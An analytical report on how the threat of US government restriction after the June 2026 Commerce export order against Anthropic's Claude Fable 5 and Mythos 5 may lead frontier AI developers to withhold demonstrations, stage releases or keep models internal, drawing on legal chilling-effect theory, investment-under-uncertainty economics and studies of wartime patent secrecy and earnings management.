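# How the threat of government restriction affects what frontier AI developers show, release and withhold

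## Government restrictions on AI models and the ways a developer can hold back

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until the summer of 2026, these companies decided when to release a model and to whom. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), explains that the company did this because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The order lasted 18 days, but every developer now knows that the government can restrict access to a model after its release.

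Suppose a company has finished a model and knows that the government might restrict it. The company has already paid for the training, and its customers will build products that stop working if the model becomes unavailable. It can launch as planned and accept the risk. Or it can drop the most striking example from its launch announcement, start with fifty customers, sell only to organisations it has checked, or keep the model for its own staff. There is only early evidence, mostly from the companies themselves, on whether developers now choose the more cautious options because of what the government might do, and whether anyone is worse off if they do.

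Such restraint is usually called a chilling effect, but that term covers only restraint from lawful, harmless conduct out of fear that the authorities may act against it. For example, a developer whose model is good at repairing bugs in old open-source software might leave this result out of the announcement because an official could take it for evidence of a hacking tool. The public loses useful information and gains no safety. Wanted deterrence is restraint from conduct that would have done harm, and it is the purpose of a restriction. For example, testers might find a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block) that gives any customer working attack code, and the developer might postpone the launch to fix the flaw because it expects the government to step in otherwise.

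Warranted and excessive caution can look identical from outside. They differ in how much harm the release would have done, and the parties rarely agree on that. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the flaw in Fable 5 as making a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Any extra care a developer has taken since June is appropriate if Sacks was right, but partly wasted if Anthropic was.

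### The export control order

Commerce acted in June through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the June action as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

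*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions that Commerce cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

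An export order could apply to a user in California because of the rule on "deemed exports". Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States legally exports it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include an engineer on a work visa, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

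Commerce can issue an "is informed" letter without the sign-off of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He also defended the decision, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he said was done by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The letter took effect at once. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the models were unavailable within hours.

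Commerce gave Anthropic little explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, points out that the department never specified which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Companies also have few ways to challenge such decisions. They ordinarily sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from that statute, so a challenger needs other grounds, such as a claim that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

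It is still unclear whether Commerce had the authority. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends prompts and receives answers, but does not receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

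Commerce could reply, as the Harvard Law Review essay anticipates, that access eventually gives away the technology, because foreign laboratories can put a massive number of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because engineers can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave that version out of the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, since a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for, say, a cyberattack tool. However, Commerce's letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

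In November, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, contrary to the bureau's earlier advice on computing services. Although the rule concerns hardware, it gives developers less reason to hope that the June interpretation was a one-off.

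### Designations and requests

A supply-chain risk designation affects a developer's revenue without restricting its models. The Pentagon gave Anthropic this label earlier in 2026, in a dispute that went to court. Under section 3252 of Title 10, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. He needs a recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment, and must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The section doesn't require advance notice to the supplier. He may also keep his reasons secret, and if he does, the supplier loses the normal routes of review. A parallel power in Title 41, open to the head of any federal agency, gives the supplier more protection. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, and can petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither power stops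 a company from offering a model to the public, but the loss of contracts may still be serious for a developer that depends on government business.

An informal request needs no legal basis. Any official can make one, before or after a launch, without giving written reasons, and it can't be appealed because it isn't a legal decision. Officials tried a request with Anthropic before they issued the export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners.

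The government may ask developers to limit their research as well as their releases. In December, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times story that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. The story rests on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it. A developer can still refuse such a request, but after June it can no longer assume that refusing will have no consequences.

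### The voluntary framework

The government began trying to formalize these contacts on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model meets that threshold, give the government access to it, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" will have it early.

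Under the order, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Some news reports have described this as a preview before public release, but public release may come much later.

In section 3(c) of the order, the White House disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, a developer can therefore ignore the framework, but the rest of the order makes that riskier. The threshold is classified, so a company can learn where its model stands only by asking. The order sets no deadline for the government to answer and doesn't require it to give reasons. Section 5(c) gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a company that feels badly treated cannot sue on the order itself. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the departments'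 existing powers, including the export powers that Commerce used ten days later.

At the July hearing, Kessler himself linked restrictions on models to getting developers to come forward. According to S&P Global, when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to do so, he said the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to curb the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the order, and that the industry now knew this. This was very likely a warning to developers.

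A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed a handful of companies and said they would not publish the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for the text, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and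 appears to have remained so.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement is. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration had begun to choose which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can make clear what it wants without issuing approvals.

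Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. War on the Rocks published a proposal for such a statute, with written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review.

The European Commission has had a comparable power since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts the EU's use of a published statute with the American reliance on a classified threshold.

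### Six ways to hold back

A developer that takes these threats seriously can respond in ways that range from mild to drastic. Developers have used most of these responses for other reasons, so an example of one does not prove that the developer feared restriction.

A developer facing possible restriction gives up the least by releasing the model but omitting a capability demonstration, which may be a benchmark result, an example, a paper or a live showing of what the model can do. In December OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic on weaknesses that both had found in cryptography now in use. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Publishing these details could have helped attackers, so withholding them looks more like desirable deterrence, or ordinary professional caution, than a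 chilling effect. Withholding the same details about a harmless result would look more like a chilling effect.

In a staged release, a small group gets the model first and access widens in steps until general availability, when any ordinary customer can use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, and RUSI quotes its stated aim of giving people time to assess the model's properties and its effects on society. No official had threatened to cut off GPT-2, so staging alone is weak evidence that a government threat influenced a developer. It is stronger evidence if the company had planned to open the model to everyone at once.

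Access tiers limit a model, or a less restricted version of it, to users who meet set conditions, and the limit does not expire. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were an example. Greenberg Traurig describes them as the same underlying model, released as Fable 5 with safeguards for general users and as Mythos 5 with certain safeguards lifted for a limited group. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security researchers, called Trusted Access for Cyber.

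A developer can go further and exclude the general public altogether, which is called enterprise-only deployment. Anthropic chose this in April 2026, two months before the export order, for Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of the two June models. According to the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, the company first gave the model to about 20 organisations and later to 150, through Project Glasswing, so that banks, software makers and communications companies could find their own weak points. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find vulnerabilities, and in the company's tests it had found them in every operating system and browser.

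A developer that keeps a model internal-only can still use it for research or to write software, but forgoes the sales. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so the public is unaware of some models with important capabilities for a time. Most finished models stay internal for some weeks or months anyway, so this would count as holding back only if it lasted longer than testing requires.

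The most a developer can hold back is to not train the model at all, which leaves nothing for the government to restrict or for outsiders to examine. Of the known cases, the reported NSA request comes closest to this, though it concerned a line of research rather than a training run.

Some ways of holding back are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. Customers notice at once when they cannot buy a model or have to apply for it. But the public learns that a developer left out a result or chose not to train a model only if someone inside the company speaks or a court obtains the documents.

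### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic made its first public statements about Claude Mythos Preview, which it went on to withhold from the general public.
- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models.
- 9 June: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners.
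- 12 June: Commerce issued the export control directive, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.
- 26 June: Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On the same day OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 30 June: Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models.
- Early August: The administration completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.
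- 29 September: Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.
- 4 October: Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
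- 2 and 3 December: The NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). A day later officials and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

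## Why the threat of a restriction could change what developers release

Lawyers and economists studied how people respond to uncertain rules long before frontier AI developers existed. They wrote about book distributors, factory owners, company accounts and polluters, but their theories also give reasons why an AI developer might hold back. Different reasons would lead to different behaviour.

### Fear of a mistaken judgment

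*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) is the leading legal account of the chilling effect, which it treats as a problem of decisions under risk in American free-speech law. A person who knows that her conduct is lawful must still consider that a court may wrongly find otherwise. She weighs that chance, the punishment and the cost of defending herself against what she would gain by going ahead, and some people in her position will stay silent. Besides fines and prison, the punishment can be the loss of a government benefit, which is on Schauer's list as quoted in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022). For a developer, that could mean losing federal contracts.

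Schauer called it benign to deter conduct the law means to prevent and invidious to chill lawful conduct, and the same penalty can do both. If officials and judges never made mistakes, and everyone knew it, even a very harsh penalty would deter only the guilty. The chill comes from the chance of error, which leads people to avoid lawful conduct that is close to what the law forbids. In a 1964 libel case, the Supreme Court worried that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they needed to.

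Schauer thought that because some errors are unavoidable, the law should choose which kind to risk. Free-speech law prefers to let some harmful speech through because it values speech so highly. It is much less obvious that AI policy should do the same. If officials wrongly clear a model that can hack into banks, the damage may be irreversible, whereas a developer can usually recover from a needless delay. So one can accept Schauer's explanation of why chilling happens and still think that a fair amount of chilling is worth tolerating.

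Penney doubts Schauer's theory. He cites a large body of psychological research in which people rarely weigh legal risks the way the theory assumes, and often don't know the law. One review he quotes found the deterrent effect of criminal penalties to be "modest to negligible". Most of this research is about individuals, though, many of them potential criminals. A frontier developer has lawyers who have read the June order and accountants who can estimate what a two-week delay would cost, so the theory probably describes a developer better than it describes most people.

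Penney himself thinks chilling is largely social conformity, in which people who are unsure what is allowed do what they think others expect of them. If AI companies behave the same way, they would imitate each other. Once one leading developer has staged a release at the government's request, others might come to see staging as normal, even for models that no official would worry about.

### Pressure without an order

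Officials can cause the same fear without making any formal decision. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission, created to protect the morals of young people, sent the book wholesaler Max Silverstein & Sons at least 35 notices listing publications it found objectionable. The commission typically asked for the firm's cooperation, or thanked the firm for it in advance, and mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. Silverstein stopped filling orders and collected the unsold copies from shops, although no law required this. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

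The U.S. Supreme Court held that this system was unconstitutional. The commission's mandate was so vague that distributors had to guess what it objected to, and they got no notice, hearing or judicial review. The Court also observed that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. A developer might likewise decide that a two-week delay isn't worth suing over, particularly if it sells to the government.

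Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the companies were substantial businesses with competent lawyers, and that they could have challenged the commission in court or ignored it. This argument applies better to OpenAI or Google than it did to a wholesaler in Rhode Island. But Harlan assumed that a company could easily get a court to review the officials' opinion, and Congress has removed the ordinary route to court review for most export control decisions.

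The Court did leave room for officials to consult companies privately if they genuinely want to help them comply with the law. It returned to the issue in 2024, in a case where the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, of pressing insurers to cut ties with the group. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it to suppress speech. The NRA won in the Supreme Court, but an appeals court dismissed its suit the next year, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, so a company may win on the principle and still get nothing. How far the protection of speech extends to the release of an AI model is also unsettled, so these cases are better evidence of how informal pressure works than of whether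 a developer would win.

### The value of waiting

A developer might also delay because it expects to know more soon. Ben Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used this idea to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. When a firm can't undo a project, it has to weigh the extra returns from starting early against what it would learn by waiting. In the working paper behind the article, Bernanke (1980) put the choice as a rule. The firm should commit now only if

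cost of delay > probability that waiting would reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

Expected profit is a poor guide to when to release a model, because it can be right to start a barely profitable project at once and postpone a very profitable one. A developer might therefore release a minor model immediately and its flagship in stages. Waiting makes sense only if bad news might arrive soon, so neither the chance that a model will sell better than expected nor uncertainty that will not be resolved soon is a reason to wait.

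This last point matters for AI because the government's threshold is classified and officials have no deadline for their answers. A developer that can get an answer about its model within two weeks has a reason to wait for it. One that expects no answer would learn nothing by waiting. It might still hold back because it fears a mistaken judgment, as in Schauer's theory, but there would be no particular moment at which it would stop holding back. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models firms that expect a one-time change in tax policy. They stop investing for a while, then carry out the postponed projects in a burst once they know the new policy. If developers are waiting in this sense, releases should cluster once the rule is settled.

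Bernanke assumed that investments are strictly irreversible, which is only partly true of a model release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. By the time it decides whether to release a model, it has already paid for the training. The theory therefore suggests that an uncertain threat would have more effect on open-weight releases, and on the decision to train the next model, than on the launch of a model that stays on the company's servers.

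Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity to a financial option. A firm that invests gives up the right to decide later, so the project has to earn enough to make up for that. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, uncertainty and investment* (1990) suggests that a government that wants more investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives or interest rates. Competition weakens the incentive to wait, because a developer that waits can lose customers to a rival.

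### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can launch a model at once or stage the release for two weeks. Staging costs $160 million in lost sales but removes the risk of a suspension, which would cost $900 million. A developer that cares only about expected profit will stage the release if the probability of a suspension is above 160/900, or about 17.8%, because the expected loss from a suspension is then more than $160 million.

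Now suppose that the government suspends 60% of dangerous models that launch without staging. It also makes mistakes, and suspends some harmless ones.

| Model | Risk of suspension | Expected loss from an immediate launch | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | $540 million | Stage |
| Harmless, few errors | 10% | $90 million | Launch |
| Harmless, more errors | 25% | $225 million | Stage |

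When errors are rare, developers use staged release only for the dangerous models, which is what the government wants. When the error rate rises to 25%, they use it for the harmless ones too. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the errors alone cause the extra caution.

The cost of a suspension discourages harmless releases only if the government sometimes suspends harmless models by mistake. If it never did, developers would launch them immediately even if a suspension cost $9 billion. At an error rate of 10%, a suspension has to cost more than $1.6 billion before developers hold back harmless models. At 25%, the threshold falls to $640 million. Deterring dangerous releases takes only a suspension that costs more than about $267 million. A government that makes many mistakes can therefore discourage fewer harmless releases by making suspensions cheaper, for instance by giving notice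 or exempting existing customers, and still deter the dangerous ones.

Wrongful suspensions can fall when the government's error rate rises, because developers stage their models instead of launching them. Suppose there are eight harmless models. At a 10% error rate, developers launch all eight, and the government wrongly suspends about one of them on average. At 25%, developers stage all eight and the government suspends none. Outsiders who counted wrongful suspensions would conclude that the government had become more careful.

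The example assumes that staging removes the risk completely. If it removed only half, developers would stage a release only if the risk reached 35.6%, and they would launch the harmless models at once even with the higher error rate. The example also assumes that developers know the risk, which they can't after a single case. Bernanke described an investor who holds an urn of black and white marbles, estimates the odds from the mix, and adds a marble after each new event. Suppose a developer's urn has one black marble, for a suspension, and four white ones, for launches without trouble. The developer puts the risk at 20% and stages its model. If a rival then launches without trouble, the estimate drops to one in six, or 16.7%, and an immediate launch becomes the better choice. With 20 black marbles and 80 white ones, the estimate also starts at 20%, but one more white marble hardly changes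 it. So when there are few precedents, developers will probably watch each other most closely, and each launch without trouble will probably make the next company more willing to launch at once.

### Clear rules and vague ones

A common argument for legislation is that clear, strict rules would chill less than vague, lenient ones. Much of the law-and-economics literature that Penney cites supports at least part of this argument. John Calfee and Richard Craswell argued in 1984 that people who don't know what the law requires will do more than it requires, to be safe. But Dru Stevenson thought that when penalties seem unknowable, some people become too cautious and others stop caring. In the invented example, the developer would launch a dangerous model if officials were so unpredictable that it faced only a 15% risk of suspension.

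Suppose developers have ten harmless models with the same costs, and a clear rule bans every model above a published test score, which three of the ten exceed. Developers hold back those three and launch the other seven. Under a vague but lenient policy, all ten face the same risk of restriction. If that risk is 25%, developers stage all ten releases, so the clear rule affects fewer models. If it is 12%, the expected loss is only $108 million, so developers launch all ten at once and the vague policy affects none.

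Even at 25%, the clear rule may not be cheaper. Staging ten models costs $1.6 billion, while banning three of them costs $2.7 billion if keeping a model off the market costs as much as a suspension.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the definition of a chill. Once a statute bans a harmless release, the loss no longer counts as a chill, even though the public still goes without the model.

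The claim is therefore true only if vagueness pushes the risk for harmless models above the point at which developers hold back, and the clear limit does not itself catch many harmless models. It is hard to know whether these conditions hold. Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, accepts that laws can chill speech but argues that the evidence is usually too crude to show which legal rule would fix the problem. Nobody can measure a difference like the one between 12% and 25%. Suneal Bedi ran an experiment in which he made a restriction on online restaurant reviews broader or narrower, and found little or no effect on what people wrote. But he varied how much the restriction covered, not how clear it was, and a restaurant reviewer has far less to lose than an AI company.

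A published limit also has a drawback for the government, because developers can tune a model to score just below it. Officials could instead keep the general standard vague and give each developer a quick, binding answer about its own model. This would remove most of the uncertainty without revealing the threshold, but the June executive order doesn't guarantee such answers.

### What silence tells customers and officials

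Economists have a separate theory that applies to what developers publish about their models. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove how good a product is will find it hard to stay silent. For example, four developers might have models worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 to a buyer who can't tell them apart without a verified test result. If all four are silent, the buyer will pay the average, 25. The developers with the models worth 30 and 40 then publish their results to get a better price. The buyer now knows that the remaining models are worth 10 and 20 and offers 15, so the developer whose model is worth 20 publishes too. Only the worst model is left, and the buyer can work out what it is worth. On this theory, if a developer leaves out a benchmark result, customers will assume it was bad.

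In practice, companies keep many things to themselves. Robert Verrecchia gave one reason in 1983: publishing can be costly, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose publishing costs 8. The developers with the two best models still publish, but the developer whose model is worth 20 would keep only 12, so it stays silent and gets 15. Outsiders can then infer from silence that a model is mediocre or worse.

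Political attention can have a much larger effect. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued in 1978 that large companies have a reason to prefer accounting methods that make their profits look smaller, since high profits attract politicians who want to tax or regulate them. An impressive capability demonstration could attract officials in the same way. Suppose this raises the cost of publishing to 30 for the developer of the best model, while it remains 8 for everyone else. The best developer would keep only 10 if it published, so it stays silent. The buyer can then no longer assume that silent developers have weak models. If only the developer whose model is worth 30 published, it would keep 22, while the other three models would sell at their average value of 23.3. So it stops publishing too, even though its own cost hasn't changed, and all four models sell for 25.

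This works only if customers can't find out for themselves what a model can do. Once a model is on sale, they can run their own tests within days, so the theory applies best to unreleased models and to capabilities that safeguards block. Frontier developers also need to impress investors, which gives them a strong reason to show off their models' capabilities regardless of what officials might think.

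Ronald Dye suggested in 1985 that companies can also stay silent because outsiders often don't know whether they have any information to disclose. A developer that gets an alarming result in a hacking test can say nothing and look like one that never ran the test. This is harder when readers expect certain tests in every system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities and risks. A worse possibility, which goes beyond Dye's theory, is that a company may decide not to run the test if a bad result would get it into trouble.

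### Restraint to keep a rule away

A developer might hold back to stop the government from making a rule, as well as to avoid a penalty. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000 with polluting companies. In their model, citizens who want a law have to spend money and effort organising for it, and the companies act first. If the companies clean up enough voluntarily, citizens have too little left to gain from a law to organise for one. Companies therefore do just enough to keep citizens from organising, which is usually less than the law would have required. Everyone can end up better off, because nobody spends money or effort on a political fight.

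For AI, this would mean restraint that outsiders can see, since hidden restraint won't persuade anyone that a law is unnecessary. Developers would announce staged releases and safety commitments, and do less once the threat of legislation faded. Each would also be tempted to leave the restraint to others, because one company's good behaviour protects the whole industry. A joint agreement such as the White House accord of September is one way around that problem, though companies may sign for other reasons.

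The strategy would probably work less well against an export order than against a law. In the model, citizens stop pushing for a law once companies have done enough, because passing one takes a lot of effort. Commerce needed only a letter to impose its order. Officials can always ask for more, so a developer that restrains itself has no assurance that they will leave it alone.

Officials have their own reasons to prefer threats to rules. In his 2011 article "Agency Threats", Tim Wu defended regulators who warn an industry informally when its technology is new and changing quickly, because a rule made too early may be wrong and hard to remove. This resembles Bernanke's argument for delay, except that the government is the one waiting. Wu thought formal law should eventually replace the threats. The harm from waiting doesn't fall on officials, since developers may hold back harmless models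 for as long as they have to guess what the government will do.

### When a threat has the opposite effect

The same threat could make a developer release a model sooner. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new rule will take effect in two weeks, with a 30% chance of blocking any model that isn't yet on the market. A staged release would then cost $160 million in lost sales plus an expected $270 million from the new rule, or $430 million in total. An immediate launch, with a 25% risk of suspension, has an expected cost of $225 million, so the developer should launch immediately. But this holds only if the rule exempts models that are already available. The June order didn't, so developers who remember it have less reason to think that an early launch will protect them.

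A developer might also choose to advertise how dangerous its model is. This could bring invitations to advise on the rules, interest from government customers, and requirements that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Economists call seeking such requirements "raising rivals' costs". Watts and Zimmerman's theory suggests that a developer would instead play down its model. The choice probably depends on whether the company expects officials to treat it as a partner or a target. A frightening announcement is hard to interpret because a company that honestly believed its model was dangerous might publish the same one.

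Finally, a developer could tell officials more while telling the public less. If a company says nothing about a capability, customers may think its model is weak, but officials may suspect it is hiding something dangerous. A private briefing reassures officials without publicizing a striking result, and the voluntary framework already provides a channel for such briefings. Researchers and competitors would lose information they used to get from published reports, while the government might know more about the models than before.

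## Chilling effects measured in other fields

Researchers have tested some of these theories by counting what people did before and after a threat or restriction that arrived on a known date. They studied wartime inventors, manufacturers, health scientists and readers of Wikipedia, but no frontier developers, so the results are a poor guide to how large an effect to expect from the June order. They are more useful for predicting which developers would react, and whether they would change what they do or only how they describe it.

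### Secret patents in the Second World War

The closest parallel to the June order is probably a wartime programme of the US Patent and Trademark Office. Under a law of July 1940, the office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence, and it suspended the patent application. From 1941, an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The law offered no appeal. Reviewers from four agencies examined the applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, but all four had to agree before the office would lift one early. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, and lifted most of them together in November 1945.

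The economist Daniel Gross studied how wartime secrecy orders affected the firms and other patent holders that received them in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). He compared each firm's patenting in the 1930s with its patenting between 1946 and 1960, and related the change to the share of its wartime applications that the patent office had made secret. Comparing a firm's patenting before and after its first order would have been misleading, because a firm receives an order only when it is busy filing patents.

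Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. If the patent office had made all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, the firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field in 1946–50 than if almost none had been made secret, allowing for the firm's pre-war record. The difference was still about 25 points in 1956–60.

The size of the drop varied widely between firms. In 1946–50 it was 67 points among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and 22 points among larger firms, though the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gross found a drop of 40 points among firms that did no research under contract for the war effort, but no detectable effect on contractors, which had a government customer even when they couldn't sell to anyone else.

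Gross's results don't rule out an effect on large companies. He also measured whether firms stopped patenting in every field, and for the early 1950s he estimated a drop of 45 points for large firms and 51 for small ones. The estimate for large firms was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on small firms. Firms that had worked in only one field before the war had a drop of 85 points, compared with 37 for diversified firms. If AI companies follow the same pattern, OpenAI and Anthropic would react more than Google, which has many other businesses.

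Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results secret. In August 1945, officials discussing a peacetime version of the programme feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work in this way. Gross thinks that at least part of the change was in research itself. Large firms usually find it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets, so they should have reacted most if firms had only changed how they protected inventions.

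The orders also kept products off the market. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. The catalogues included about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Other inventors also built less on patents that stayed secret longer. Among secret patents from firms without war contracts, those filed in 1945, which stayed secret only briefly, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940.

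The programme did keep inventions secret. Technical terms from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. The fields with the most orders also grew quickly before and after the war, so the total loss of invention may have been small.

The main weakness of Gross's study for the AI case is that everyone in his main sample had received at least one order. A firm that avoided radar research because it feared an order, and so never got one, isn't in the data. His results apply most directly to Anthropic, which has lost access to its own product, and less to competitors that only watched. Firms' behaviour after 1945 is better evidence about fear, because most of the orders were no longer in force but Congress kept the power to issue them and made it permanent in 1951. Firms may have stayed away because they expected new orders, or because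 returning to research they had abandoned was too expensive, and Gross can't separate these explanations.

### Profits during import investigations

The firms Gross studied had lost control of an invention. Companies may also change what they disclose when officials are only examining them, as Watts and Zimmerman's theory of political attention predicts. Jennifer Jones tested a version of this prediction in her 1991 paper "Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations". She studied 23 companies that stood to gain from tariffs or quotas on foreign competitors, in five American industries including carmaking, steelmaking and shoemaking. The US International Trade Commission investigated whether imports had injured each industry, and low profits helped to show injury.

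A company can lower its reported profit without losing any cash, for example by writing down the value of old stock this year instead of next year. Accountants call such non-cash entries accruals. Some are a normal part of business, so Jones used each company's earlier years to estimate what its accruals should have been:

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + c × (plant and equipment ÷ assets) + unexplained part

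Assets are measured at the start of the year. A strongly negative unexplained part suggests that managers pushed profits down. Jones found this in the year the commission completed its investigation, but not in the year before or after. The timing makes deliberate behaviour more likely, because a company that was merely pessimistic about its business would not have been pessimistic only for that year.

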